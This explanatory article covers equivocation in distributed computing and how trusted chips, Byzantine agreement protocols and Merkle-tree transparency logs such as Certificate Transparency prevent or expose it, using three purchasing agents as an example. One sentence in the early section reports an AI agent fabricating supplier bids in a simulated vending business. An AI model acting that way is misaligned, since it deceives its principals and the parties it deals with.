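# Transparency logs, gossip and blockchains as substitutes for trusted hardware against equivocation

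## What is equivocation, and how do trusted chips prevent it?

In distributed computing, equivocation means making contradictory statements to different parties when the protocol (the agreed rules for exchanging messages) requires the same statement to all. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) named this behaviour and proposed a remedy: a small trusted component on each computer that ties the computer to a single version of each statement. Such hardware is one way to obtain non-equivocation, the guarantee that no two correct parties accept different statements from the same speaker for the same numbered slot. Public append-only logs, readers comparing what they were shown, outside witnesses and blockchains can provide something similar in software, but they differ from the chip in whom users must trust and how long users must wait.

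### Three agents and one order

Suppose three software agents, A, B and D, buy parts for three different companies and have agreed to pool their orders. Each tells the others how many units it will buy, and if the total reaches 300, the supplier gives all three a bulk price. A and B each want 100 units. D tells A that it will buy 100 units but tells B that it will buy none.

A gets a total of 300 units and signs the bulk contract. B gets a total of 200, concludes that the pool has failed, and orders from another supplier. A is now the only buyer committed to the 300-unit contract, even though both applied the agreed rule correctly to the numbers they had.

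Plain lying does a different kind of damage. If D had told both A and B that it would buy 100 units and then bought none, both would have lost money, but they would have made the same decision based on the same record and would have the same complaint against D. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes an AI agent that fabricated supplier bids while running a simulated vending-machine business. A fabricated bid is a false statement, but it becomes equivocation only if the agent gives another party a different version of something both should have been told in the same way.

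If D announces 100 units to A and sends B nothing, B at least knows that a number is missing, although it cannot tell whether D stayed silent or the network is slow. But if the agents' rules count a missing announcement as an order of zero, D can make A and B act on different numbers just as well by staying silent as by sending them conflicting announcements.

Many familiar frauds work the same way as D's. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of electronic money, where a counterfeiter tells two payees that the same banknote is unspent, and auctions without a central auctioneer, where a bidder misstates its current bid to manipulate its rivals.

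### How many participants an agreement needs

A participant with a crash fault stops permanently. A participant with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including lying and colluding. By convention, n is the number of participants and f is the largest number that may be faulty. For the purchasing agents, n = 3 and f = 1.

Most defences against Byzantine faults rely on hashes and signatures. A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, and in practice nobody can find two messages with the same hash. The hash of "D buys 100" can therefore identify that message, since "D buys 0" has a different hash. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature for a given message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If D signs "D buys 100", A can verify that the message came from D.

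A can also forward the signed message to B, who can run the same check. This property is called transferable authentication. *Neither non-equivocation nor transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains it as the ability to pass a proof on to another party. Some forms of authentication, such as message authentication codes, lack this property. A message authentication code is a tag that the sender and receiver compute with a shared secret key. The tag assures A that D sent the message, but it proves nothing to B, because A holds the same key and could have made the tag itself.

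In an asynchronous network, where messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to reach agreement when up to f of them are faulty. The minimum falls to 2f + 1 if something prevents equivocation and the participants sign their messages. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that the lower minimum requires both conditions.

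Three agents with one liar is the smallest case in which the difference matters, because with f = 1, 3f + 1 is four and 2f + 1 is three. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) works through an example that applies directly to the purchasing agents. Suppose two votes out of three settle D's order. The agents can't wait for all three votes, because a faulty agent might never send one. D proposes "100" to A and votes for it, then proposes "0" to B and votes for that. A counts two votes for 100, its own and D's, and decides on 100. B counts two votes for 0, its own and D's, and decides on 0.

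A fourth, honest agent would block this. With n = 4, each agent waits for three votes. Any two sets of three agents share at least two members, and at most one of those is D, so at least one honest agent belongs to both sets. An honest agent votes only one way, so the two sets cannot settle on different numbers. In general, with 3f + 1 participants, at most f of whom lie, any two sets of 2f + 1 voters share at least f + 1 members, which is one more than the number of possible liars.

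With 2f + 1 participants and sets of f + 1 votes, two sets may share only one member, and that member may be a liar. If the liar cannot vote two ways, this overlap is still enough to keep a single vote consistent. Zhang and colleagues caution that working protocols need additional mechanisms to compensate for the smaller overlap, and that earlier designs often sent more messages to do so. Even so, a group that wants to survive ten liars needs only 21 members with protection against equivocation, compared with 31 without it.

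Chun and colleagues say that equivocation is why three parties can't reach agreement when one is a liar. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, give the same explanation for the general requirement that n > 3f. They add that a global broadcast channel, on which every participant hears the same thing, lowers the requirement to n > 2f. The channel doesn't have to be a chip, so software is also a candidate for providing it.

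### What the chip does

Attested append-only memory, designed by Chun and colleagues, gives each computer a set of numbered logs inside the trusted component. Software on the computer can append a value to the next free slot, but no command can overwrite a slot. With each entry the component also computes a running hash, d_H = h(H‖x‖d_{H−1}), where H is the slot number, x the new value, h the hash function and ‖ the joining of strings. This short string fixes everything appended up to that point. On request, the component produces an attestation, which is a message it signs giving the contents of a slot. The attestation repeats a random number that the reader chose and included in the request, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a fresh one.

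Suppose the three agents agree that slot 7 of D's log is for D's order in the current pool. D appends the hash of "100 units" and sends A the message and the attestation for slot 7. To convince B that it will buy none, D would need an attestation that slot 7 contains the hash of "0 units", and the component has no command that produces one. D can only show B the entry it showed A or stay silent. A and B do not need to exchange any messages, which Levin and colleagues regard as the main advantage of trusted hardware over earlier methods.

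Levin and colleagues also showed that the component can be much smaller, with little more than a counter and a key. D's software submits the hash of a message and a new, higher counter value. The component signs the hash together with the old and new values, then raises the counter to the new value. Since the counter never goes down, no two messages can receive the same number. In the systems that *Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) surveys, receivers accept only one message per counter value from each sender. D could still try sending message 7 to A and message 8 to B. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues have receivers reject any message whose number does not directly follow the last one, so B would notice that it never got message 7.

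D can still make false statements, because the component signs whatever hash D's software submits. D's owner can also unplug the component. According to Chun and colleagues, a faulty machine can then only stop or give everyone the same false information.

### How long the chip takes

In *uBFT* (2022), Aguilera, Murat and colleagues timed a trusted counter on Intel SGX. SGX is a feature of some Intel processors that runs code in an enclave, a region of memory closed to the rest of the machine. Each call to the enclave took between 7 and 12.5 microseconds. A protected message from one sender to two receivers, the same arrangement as D, A and B, took at least about 16 microseconds. This figure is approximate because the machines with the fast network had no SGX, so the team measured the enclave on a separate computer. They also ran MinBFT, a complete agreement protocol built on such counters,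 with the enclave's delay emulated. In its original configuration, MinBFT took at least 566 microseconds from request to reply.

These figures are for machines in one data centre. Companies in different cities would have to add the travel time of their messages, which soon becomes far longer than all the other delays. *Breaking Fault Lines* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a latency of less than 670 milliseconds in a wide-area setting for Raftel, an agreement protocol that uses SGX. A software substitute should therefore be compared with some tens of microseconds on top of the network delay for a single statement from D, and with well under a second for a full round of agreement among distant machines.

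Older hardware was far slower. In 2009, Levin and colleagues measured 106 to 230 milliseconds per attestation on a smartcard. Chun and colleagues ran their component as ordinary software instead of building a chip, and added an artificial delay of one microsecond to each call. Their tests with longer delays help in judging substitutes for trusted chips. In the version that tolerates faults in nearly half the machines, a file-system workload took 29.5 seconds with the one-microsecond delay and 192.5 seconds with a one-millisecond delay, which is roughly the time of a call to another machine on the same local network. Grouping the calls reduced the longer time to 101.6 seconds. A trusted log that sits across a network can therefore slow a busy system considerably, but the delay would hardly matter for three agents that place a few orders a day.

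### Why look for a substitute

Trusted chips increase the number of liars a group can tolerate only if more than two-thirds of the machines have one. Wen and colleagues analysed groups in which only m of the n machines have a trusted execution environment, the general name for features such as SGX, and found that the number of faulty machines f must satisfy f < max(n/3, m/2). A group of nine machines can therefore tolerate two faulty ones with either no chips or six, three with seven chips, and four with nine. In a group of three agents, all three machines need a chip for the group to tolerate one liar. A single chip on D's computer would stop D from equivocating, but A and B do not know in advance which of the three will lie.

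It is hard to equip every machine with trusted hardware when each has a different owner. Wen and colleagues observe that cloud providers offer the hardware only on certain machine types and in certain regions, often at extra cost, and that Intel has withdrawn SGX from its processors for personal computers. Organisations also replace their equipment at different times and follow different purchasing policies.

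The design of Levin and colleagues also requires trust in the manufacturer, which installs a private key in each component and vouches that no outsider knows it. Anyone who obtains that key can sign two messages with the same number. Chun and colleagues distinguish between a well-meaning owner whose software has been attacked and a malicious owner. Agents that belong to different companies must allow for malicious owners. Chun and colleagues consider five ways to build the component, and only tamper-resistant hardware and a separate service run by a trusted provider remain secure in that case.

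Chun and colleagues thought in 2007 that physical attacks on such hardware would be too expensive to matter in most situations. More recent designs tend to leave them out of scope. Wen and colleagues do not defend against side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing, and Leinweber and Hartenstein assume that operators do not tamper with their own chips. That assumption is reasonable for the regulated federations they have in mind, but much less so when D's owner keeps the chip in its own building and could profit from breaking it.

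Even an intact chip can equivocate if someone restores an earlier copy of its state. An enclave loses its working memory when it stops, so it encrypts its state and stores it on the computer's ordinary disk. *Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encryption protects the stored state from alteration but does not show that it is the latest copy. D's owner could copy the disk when the counter stands at 6 and let D send message 7 to A. The owner could then restart the enclave from the saved copy and have it sign a different message 7 for B, so both messages would have valid signatures.

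The defences against this rollback attack reduce the chip's advantages. Liu and colleagues report that a hardware counter that survives restarts takes about 97 milliseconds to advance and 35 to read. Advancing it takes some six thousand times as long as the 16 microseconds of the unprotected SGX counter. Counters that other machines maintain in software add one or two rounds of communication per update. One protocol that Liu and colleagues review needs 3f + 1 machines again, so it loses the reduction in participants that the chip was meant to provide.

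Newer hardware has not solved this problem. Confidential virtual machines, which shield a whole virtual computer instead of one small enclave, have no such counter of their own. The storage system in *CVM-Store* (2026) therefore relies on an outside trusted party, such as a nearby SGX enclave or a remote service, to confirm that its stored state is current. Owners who choose this hardware to avoid depending on an outside service may still need one.

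## What must a software channel guarantee to replace the chip?

Software can replace the chip only if it meets the same requirement, which Clement and colleagues state precisely. Each speaker p attaches a number k to every message m. The participants share a check, written valid_p(k, m), which is true only if p produced m and k vouches for it. Non-equivocation means that, for any speaker and any number,

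valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) together imply m = m′.

If "100 units" passes the check for slot 7 of D's log, "0 units" cannot pass it, no matter who runs the check or when. In restating the definition, *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) requires that every participant be able to call the same check and that the check always finish. The second requirement matters for software because a check that waits on a remote server may never finish.

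The definition leaves open what performs the check, so a log or a committee could do it as well as a chip.

### Signatures without non-equivocation

Clement and colleagues measured the value of non-equivocation with a task called reliable broadcast, in which one participant sends a message to all the others. If the sender is honest, every honest participant must accept its message. If the sender is dishonest, the honest participants must either all accept the same message or all accept nothing. Full agreement is at least as hard as reliable broadcast, so it is impossible whenever reliable broadcast is.

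Digital signatures alone do not make it possible with three participants and one liar. The proof compares three runs of the same protocol on a network that can delay messages for any length of time. With D as the speaker, they go as follows:

- **Run 1.** D is honest and orders 100 units. B crashes before the start. A hears from D but never from B. Since A cannot wait forever for an agent that may be dead, it eventually accepts 100.
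- **Run 2.** D is honest and orders 0 units. A crashes before the start. By the same reasoning, B eventually accepts 0.
- **Run 3.** A and B are honest and D is the liar. D treats A exactly as in Run 1 and B exactly as in Run 2. The network holds back every message between A and B until both have decided.

In Run 3, A has received the same messages as in Run 1, so it accepts 100, while B has received the same messages as in Run 2, so it accepts 0. The argument assumes only that the protocol works in the first two runs, so a cleverer protocol cannot help. Replacing each agent with f participants extends the argument to larger groups, which is why the limit of 3f + 1 stands.

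The signatures are valid throughout, since D signed both orders. Once the network recovers, A can send B the signed "100" and both will hold proof that D lied, but A will already have signed the bulk contract.

### Non-equivocation without signatures

In the opposite case, every agent has something that prevents it from making contradictory statements, but no agent can pass on proof of what it heard. This time D is honest and A lies. D orders 0 units, and the network delays its message to B. Meanwhile, A tells B that D ordered 100.

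B cannot ignore A's report, because D may really have ordered 100 and then crashed after A accepted the order but before D's message reached B. In that case, reliable broadcast would require B to accept 100 based on A's report. B cannot tell that case from the actual one, so it accepts 100 while D stands by its own order of 0. A has not contradicted itself, so a device that blocks only contradictions does not stop it.

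Decentralized Thoughts points out a limit to this argument. D could wait to learn what B had heard before accepting anything, and the honest agents might still agree with each other, though on an order that D never placed. Some weaker form of broadcast may therefore be possible with 2f + 1 participants and no signatures. In a shared log, each entry needs the speaker's own signature, because otherwise whoever runs the log could invent an order from D.

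### What the two achieve together

With both properties, the three agents can achieve reliable broadcast by having whoever receives D's order forward it to everyone and then accept it. If D sends "100 units" only to A, A forwards the message with D's attestation, and B checks the attestation and accepts 100 too. B would have to trust A if there were no attestation, and might already have accepted a different order from D if D could equivocate.

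Forwarding of this kind is normally a defence against crashes. Clement and colleagues proved more generally that any protocol that survives f crashes can be translated into one that survives f Byzantine faults with the same number of participants. In their translation, each message carries its number, the sender's signature, and a list of everything the sender has received and sent so far. The receiver starts a fresh copy of the sender's program, feeds it the listed inputs, and checks that it produces the listed outputs. The receiver then runs the same checks on every message in the list.

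A message that the program would never have sent fails this replay, and the receiver discards it. To the other participants, a sender that breaks the rules looks like one that has stopped sending. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the same intuition, that faulty participants who must show how they produced their messages can do damage only by leaving messages out.

With replay alone, a dishonest sender could still run the program twice on different inputs and produce two histories that both pass. The numbering prevents this. Any two histories that honest participants receive from one sender must be identical, or one must be the beginning of the other.

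The translation needs no extra messages, but each message grows with the history. Clement and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical, and suggest that participants reuse earlier checks and agree on checkpoints. More recent designs aim for the same result at a usable speed. *Recipe* (2025) does this for crash-tolerant protocols on modern cloud hardware, and *TNIC* (2025) builds the two properties into a network card.

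The replay also treats inputs from outside the protocol as valid, which matters for the purchasing agents because the number of units D's company wants is such an input. D can give its program the number 100 with no intention of buying anything, and every check will succeed.

### A ladder of guarantees

Non-equivocation is one of several guarantees a channel might offer. The table ranks four of them from weakest to strongest by what each would do for A and B.

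| Guarantee | What A and B can rely on | What D can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Later detection | If D signed two versions, they can prove it once they compare | Mislead both of them until they compare |
| Prevention | They never accept different versions | Tell A and leave B with nothing |
| Reliable broadcast | If one accepts a version, the other eventually does too | Tell nobody, and leave them unsure how long to wait |
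| Total order | They read the same entries, from all speakers, in the same order | Tell both the same lie, or write nothing |

Signatures are enough to detect equivocation after it happens. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* divides provable faults into equivocation and evasion, where evasion means sending a message that the sender could not properly have sent given what it had received. When message delays have no known limit, equivocation is easier to detect, because two contradictory statements signed by the same sender are complete evidence, while evidence of evasion also depends on what the sender had received. Silence proves nothing in such a network, because the missing message may only be delayed.

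The chip provides prevention, the level that Aguilera and colleagues call consistent broadcast. Madsen (2023), in *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution*, explains why a chip alone provides no more than this. The chip is located with the speaker, who can still choose whom to tell, so Madsen calls its guarantee weak non-equivocation. Strong non-equivocation requires protection in the channel, which leaves the speaker able to tell only everyone or no one.

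Even the strong version leaves a gap. Madsen gives the example of a business process in which either of two companies may take the opening step, but not both. One company takes its step without telling anyone. The other sees the opening step as still free and takes its own. Together they have broken their rules, although neither has contradicted itself.

A totally ordered channel resolves this case, because a step counts only once it is on the common list, and the earlier entry wins. But as Madsen notes of solutions based on agreement, a company can then no longer act independently. It has to submit a request, wait, and accept that the request may fail.

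### Why total order gives more than the chip

A totally ordered channel does not have to stop D from contradicting itself. Suppose D writes "100 units" for slot 7 and later writes "0 units" for the same slot. A and B see the two entries in the same order, so if the agents have agreed that the first entry for a slot counts, both use 100. Everyone can see that D is unreliable, but A and B still act on the same number.

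The same method deals with selective silence, which the chip cannot prevent. The agents can agree that a closing entry ends each pool and that a buyer with no order before that entry counts as zero. A and B apply this rule to the same list, so they get the same total. With chips, they would depend on D to show them its log. *Communication-Efficient BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption* points out that nobody can force a faulty participant to present its log's latest state.

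With a totally ordered channel, the number of honest agents also stops mattering. A group of 21 agents with chips can tolerate up to ten liars, because its members must agree by voting. If the same 21 agents read a totally ordered channel instead, two honest agents will read the same list and calculate the same total even if the other 19 are liars.

*Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, by Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, makes this separation explicit by distinguishing validators, who run the channel, from clients, who read its output. Its results hold for any number of dishonest clients, and the limit on liars applies to the validators instead. The purchasing agents must therefore judge how far they can trust whoever runs the channel, rather than how many of the agents are honest.

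Even with a perfect broadcast channel, the group still needs an honest majority (n > 2f) for tasks in which its decision must follow the opinion of its honest members. If the agents vote and the liars outnumber the others, the liars win, and the channel ensures only that the honest agents agree on what the result was.

### Is a shared log stronger than a chip?

*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) divides trusted hardware that prevents equivocation into two classes, one more powerful than the other. The weaker class includes trusted counters and trusted logs, such as the designs of Chun et al. and Levin et al. Hardware in the stronger class behaves like shared memory in which each participant has a region that everyone can read but only that participant can change.

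The difference concerns what happens when the network separates two honest participants, A and B. Shared memory guarantees what Ben-David and Nayak call unidirectional communication, which means that if A and B send each other messages in the same round, at least one receives the other's message before starting its next round. Each participant writes its message to its own region, then reads everyone else's. Whichever of A and B writes second finds the other's message, because it starts reading only after writing.

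Chips give no such guarantee. The network can delay messages between A and B for any length of time, and each has to continue without waiting for the other, which may have crashed. Both may therefore go through many rounds without hearing from each other, although neither ever receives contradictory statements.

The write-then-read rule can expose D without direct contact between A and B. Suppose D writes "100 units" in its own region, lets A read it, and replaces it with "0 units" before B looks. A copies "100" into its region with its signature, B copies "0" into its own, and then each reads all the regions. At least one of them finds the contradiction and refuses to go on. The broadcast protocol in *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement*, as Ben-David and Nayak describe it, requires f + 1 matching copies and no conflicting ones. It then repeats the step so that anyone who finishes has a proof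 the others can safely adopt. *You can lie but not deny* (2025) notes that this broadcast tolerates liars if n > 2f.

A public log that everyone can read and write would belong to the stronger class if it met two conditions. First, no participant could erase or alter another's entries, which an append-only list of signed entries ensures. Second, once a writer learned that its entry was in the log, every later reader would have to see that entry. A and B could then each append a message and then read the whole log, and the argument about who wrote second would apply unchanged.

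The second condition is the difficult one. If a log issues receipts before publishing the entries, A and B can both hold receipts, both read the log, and both miss each other's message. Out-of-date copies cause the same problem, and so does an operator that shows different readers different lists. If the log is merely slow, A and B can wait for the longest possible publication delay before they read, but this makes them depend on a time limit and does not help against a dishonest operator.

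Ben-David and Nayak prove that the two classes are equivalent when f = 1 and n is at least 3, which covers the three purchasing agents. Each agent broadcasts a signed message, waits until it has messages from two of the three agents, counting its own, and then broadcasts everything it has received as a bundle. If A and B have not heard from each other, D's bundle must contain a message from one of them, and reliable broadcast prevents D from sending them different bundles. At least one of the two therefore learns what the other sent. The separation proof applies when f is at least 2, so a group of five with two liars could gain something from a shared log that chips do not provide.

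### Adding participants

Agents that have no chips and no outside channel can still achieve reliable broadcast if more than two-thirds of them are honest. Bracha's 1984 protocol, which Clement and colleagues reproduce, does this without signatures. It needs n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of agents and f is the number of faulty ones it must tolerate, so the three agents have to add a fourth, C.

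The protocol starts when the speaker sends its statement to everyone. Each participant then sends everyone an "echo" of the first version it received. A participant that receives enough echoes of one version (three in a group of four) sends everyone a "ready" message for that version. It also sends one if it receives f + 1 ready messages for the version (here two), because at least one of them must come from an honest participant. It accepts the version once it has n − f ready messages for it (here three).

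Suppose D sends "100" to A and "0" to B and C. A echoes 100, while B and C echo 0. At most two nodes, A and D, can echo 100, which is one short of the three echoes it needs. If D also echoes 0 to B and C, each of them counts three echoes and sends a ready message for 0. A receives those two ready messages and sends its own. A, B and C then all accept 0, even though D sent 100 to A.

If D tells each of the other three a different number, no version gets enough echoes and nobody accepts anything. The three can never safely stop waiting, because D's messages may only be slow. *Good-case and Bad-case Latency of Unauthenticated Byzantine Broadcast* (2021) puts the protocol's delay at three rounds of messages in the good case, where the speaker is honest, and four in the bad case. The wait is therefore short, and the main drawback is that the purchasing group would have to find a fourth company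 and would still be protected against only one liar.

### Limiting the delay

If the agents know the longest time a message can take to arrive, they need no additional member. Dolev and Strong's 1983 protocol uses signatures and tolerates any number f < n of liars in f + 1 rounds, each long enough for every message to arrive. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) works through the case of one liar and two rounds, which is the case of A, B and D.

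The obvious two-round protocol almost works. In round 1, D sends its signed order. In round 2, A and B forward whatever they received. Each then accepts the order if it has exactly one number and treats it as void if it has none or two. If D sent "100" to A and "0" to B, both end up with two numbers and treat the order as void.

D can defeat this by waiting. It sends nothing in round 1, then sends "100" to A at the end of round 2. A has one number and accepts it, but has no time left to forward it to B. B therefore has no number and declares the order void.

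Dolev and Strong closed this gap by requiring more signatures on messages that arrive later. In round 1 an agent accepts an order signed by D alone, but in round 2 a second agent must also have signed it. D's late message to A carries one signature, so A rejects it. To get a second signature, D would have had to send the order to A or B in round 1, and an honest agent that signs an order immediately forwards it to everyone.

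The rule also defeats selective silence. If D sends "100" to A in round 1 and nothing to B, A adds its signature and forwards the order. B receives it in round 2 with two signatures, and both agents accept 100.

To tolerate up to f liars, the protocol requires one more signature on an order in each round. An order that arrives in round f + 1 must carry f + 1 different signatures, so at least one honest participant has signed it and already sent it to everyone. No deterministic protocol can guarantee the result in fewer rounds. Tolerating ten liars therefore takes eleven rounds, and the total volume of messages grows in proportion to n²f, where n is the number of participants.

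The protocol works only if the messages that A and B forward to each other arrive before round 2 ends. If they arrive later, A holds only "100" and B holds only "0", so neither purchasing agent can tell that the other received a different value. Ben-David and Nayak note that a safe time limit often has to be very long, which makes such protocols slow in practice. Agents that order parts a few times a day could tolerate rounds of several minutes, but a trading system could not.

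The protocol also does little for anyone who was offline while it ran. An agent can't prove afterwards that a message reached it in round 1 and not an hour later, so a supplier that examines the signatures the next day can't repeat the agents' decision. Sridhar and colleagues found that this explains a long-standing puzzle about how many dishonest validators a system can tolerate when message delays have a known limit. Protocols in the style of Dolev and Strong tolerate up to 99 per cent, but only for readers who are always online and pass on what they receive. For readers who go offline or only listen, no protocol can remain both correct and responsive once half the validators are dishonest. Against readers who only listen, the dishonest validators can simulate two complete and plausible executions and show each reader a different one.

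### One server that nobody trusts

The simplest arrangement is a single server that stores the orders, run by someone the agents do not fully trust. Mazières and Shasha (2002) worked out what the agents can still guarantee if they have no other contact with each other, and called it fork consistency. If the server hides even one agent's change from another, those two agents will never see each other's changes again.

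Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) built a network file system with this property, described in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*. They explain it with a simplified version in which the server keeps one ordered list of all operations. Before adding an entry, a user downloads the list and checks that the signatures are valid and that their own last entry is still there. The user then signs the new entry together with the entire history before it.

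Suppose the server's owner colludes with D. The server shows A a list with D's order for 100 units, and shows B a list with D's order for none. A adds an entry recording that it has signed the bulk contract, and B adds one recording that it has bought elsewhere. A's signature now covers a history that includes "100", so if the server ever shows B that entry or any later one from A, B will see that the histories do not match. To avoid detection, the server must permanently hide A's new entries from B and B's from A.

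The working system replaces the long histories with short lists of counts. Each user signs a list of how many operations it has seen from each user. After a split, A's latest list might show three operations by A and one by B, while B's shows two by A and two by B. A's list has the higher count for A and B's has the higher count for B, so the two lists can't belong to a single history.

According to Li and colleagues, no system can offer stronger integrity without a trusted online party. If A writes an order and disconnects before B arrives, the server can discard the order, and B will see exactly what it would have seen if A had never connected. Signatures don't help B detect this, because B has no reason to suspect that the order exists.

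Fork consistency is therefore on the lowest level of the ladder, later detection, although it makes the deception harder to maintain. B still loses its bulk price as soon as it acts on the false list. The permanent split helps only if A and B eventually communicate by another route.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten how long a deception can last. A small trusted machine could write the time to one file every five seconds, and any two users who both see its latest update would know that a split between them is at most five seconds old. Alternatively, users could keep comparing their latest operations directly with each other. The most cautious users would stop work whenever they lost contact, so a broken connection could delay them but could not hide a split.

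### What software has to bring in

Yandamuri and colleagues describe two known ways to tolerate lying by a third or more of the participants: assume a limit on message delay, or give the participants trusted hardware. The three-run proof shows why software has few options. D succeeds in Run 3 because it can sign two different orders, messages between A and B can arrive after both have decided, and A and B have nobody else to ask.

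A chip prevents D from signing both orders. Software on D's own computer cannot, because D's owner controls the computer and the signing key. A and B can still expose the lie afterwards using only signatures. To avoid acting on different orders, however, they need either a limit on how long messages take or another party, which may be a fourth buyer, the operator of a log, or the validators of a blockchain.

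## How does a transparency log hold a speaker to one statement?

A transparency log is a public append-only list whose operator can prove that an entry is in it and that earlier entries haven't changed. If the purchasing agents agree to count an order only after it appears in the log, A and B depend on the operator rather than on what D tells each of them, and the two proofs limit how much they must trust the operator.

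### A tree of eight entries

Both proofs come from a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into a single hash. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out exact rules for public logs of website certificates and note that the same mechanism works for any kind of data.

Suppose a log holds eight entries, e0 to e7, and e5 is D's signed order for 100 units. The operator first hashes each entry, so that h5 = H(0x00 ‖ e5), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins strings. It then hashes the results in pairs, so that h45 = H(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5), and continues pairing until one hash remains, the root.

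```
                     root
               /              \
          h0123                h4567
         /     \              /     \
      h01       h23        h45       h67
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the two kinds of hash. Without them, someone could present the string h4 ‖ h5 as an entry.

If the operator alters a single character of e2, then h2, h23, h0123 and the root all change. The root therefore fixes the content and order of all eight entries. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is the log's checkpoint.

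Now D sends A its order, and A wants to know whether the order is in the log. A has the checkpoint but none of the other seven entries. The inclusion proof for e5 consists of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. A computes h5 from the order itself and works up the tree:

1. h45 = H(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
2. h4567 = H(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
3. root = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

If the last result equals the root in the checkpoint, the order is in the log. To fake a proof for an order it had never logged, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

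The proof also fixes the entry's position. A placed the first supplied hash on the left, the second on the right and the third on the left because the entry is at position 5, which is 101 in binary. Reading from the right, each 1 puts the supplied hash on the left and each 0 puts it on the right. For position 4, which is 100 in binary, A would have to place the same three hashes right, right, left, which would give a different root. Trees whose size is not a power of two need an extra rule, but the position and size still determine the sides.

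Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with a billion entries therefore needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. With 32-byte hashes, that is about 960 bytes.

A consistency proof compares two checkpoints. Suppose A saved a checkpoint when the log had four entries, so the saved root is h0123. The log now has eight, and the operator sends A a single hash, h4567. A computes H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567) and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the new tree contains the old one, unaltered, as its left half.

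Other sizes take a little more work. If the old tree had three entries, its root was H(0x01 ‖ h01 ‖ h2), and the operator sends h2, h3, h01 and h4567. A rebuilds the old root from h01 and h2, then adds h3 and h4567 to rebuild the new one. Both roots depend on h01 and h2, so the first three entries must be the same in both trees. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum proof length as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, which is 31 hashes for a billion entries.

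The running hash in Chun and colleagues' trusted component also fixes a whole history in one short string. But a reader checking an old entry against that string alone would have to rehash everything appended since, which could take a billion steps instead of 30.

### How the web came to use logs

Public logs of this kind came into wide use because of a problem with certificate authorities, the organisations that sign certificates stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. Browsers use these certificates to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates.

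An attacker in that position can equivocate on the authority's behalf. Most people see the site's real key, while a few victims see the attacker's key with an equally valid signature. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) points out that such a certificate might never be widely noticed, because few users would encounter it. Google engineers began work on a remedy in 2011, and in 2013 Google launched the first log of the system now known as Certificate Transparency.

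Under this system, an authority submits each certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log's operator checks that the certificate comes from a recognised authority and returns a signed promise to include it, called a signed certificate timestamp. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate, and browsers reject certificates with too few of them. Monitors download the logs' entries and look for certificates that a domain's owner did not request. The owner can then ask the authority to revoke the certificate, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority.

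The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that between February 2024 and August 2025 the authority Fina CA issued twelve unauthorised certificates for an address used by Cloudflare. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes the purpose of a log as gaining time. Users can accept an entry immediately because the operator can never withdraw it, and someone who knows whether it is genuine can check it later.

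Anyone who sees two different orders from D for the same pool knows that D has broken the rules, even without knowing which number D meant. Certificates are harder to check in this respect, because a site may legitimately have several and only the domain's owner can tell whether one is genuine.

### A promise to log later

In the original design, which RFC 6962 described in June 2013, the operator answers a submission at once with its signed promise and adds the certificate to the tree later. The deadline for adding it, called the maximum merge delay, is 24 hours by convention. According to Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, the designers did this to avoid slowing down certificate issuance. Anyone who holds a promise can later ask for an inclusion proof, and if the operator fails to supply one, Laurie and colleagues treat that as evidence of misconduct.

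During this day-long delay, D could submit both "100 units" and "0 units" and receive a promise for each, even from an honest operator. D could then send one promise to A and the other to B. Neither order would have to appear in the log until the next day, long after A had signed the bulk contract. An operator's promise is only another signature, so on its own it provides later detection, the lowest level on the ladder of guarantees.

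### Why operators changed the design

The old design also became expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also operates logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. According to Aas, its old logs cost close to seven figures a year in cloud fees, mainly because they kept their data in relational databases, with 7 to 10 terabytes in each six-month portion. One test log failed when its database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes. Readers repeatedly overloaded the databases by trying to download whole logs, and when operators limited the download rate, monitors took longer to find bad certificates.

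MerkleMap, which monitors certificates, disputes the cost in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in Amazon's database service would cost about $27,600 a year. It estimates the whole database infrastructure at no more than $100,000 to $200,000 on Amazon, or under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. These figures are calculated from list prices, whereas Aas reports what Let's Encrypt was paying, but they suggest that another operator could have run the old design for much less.

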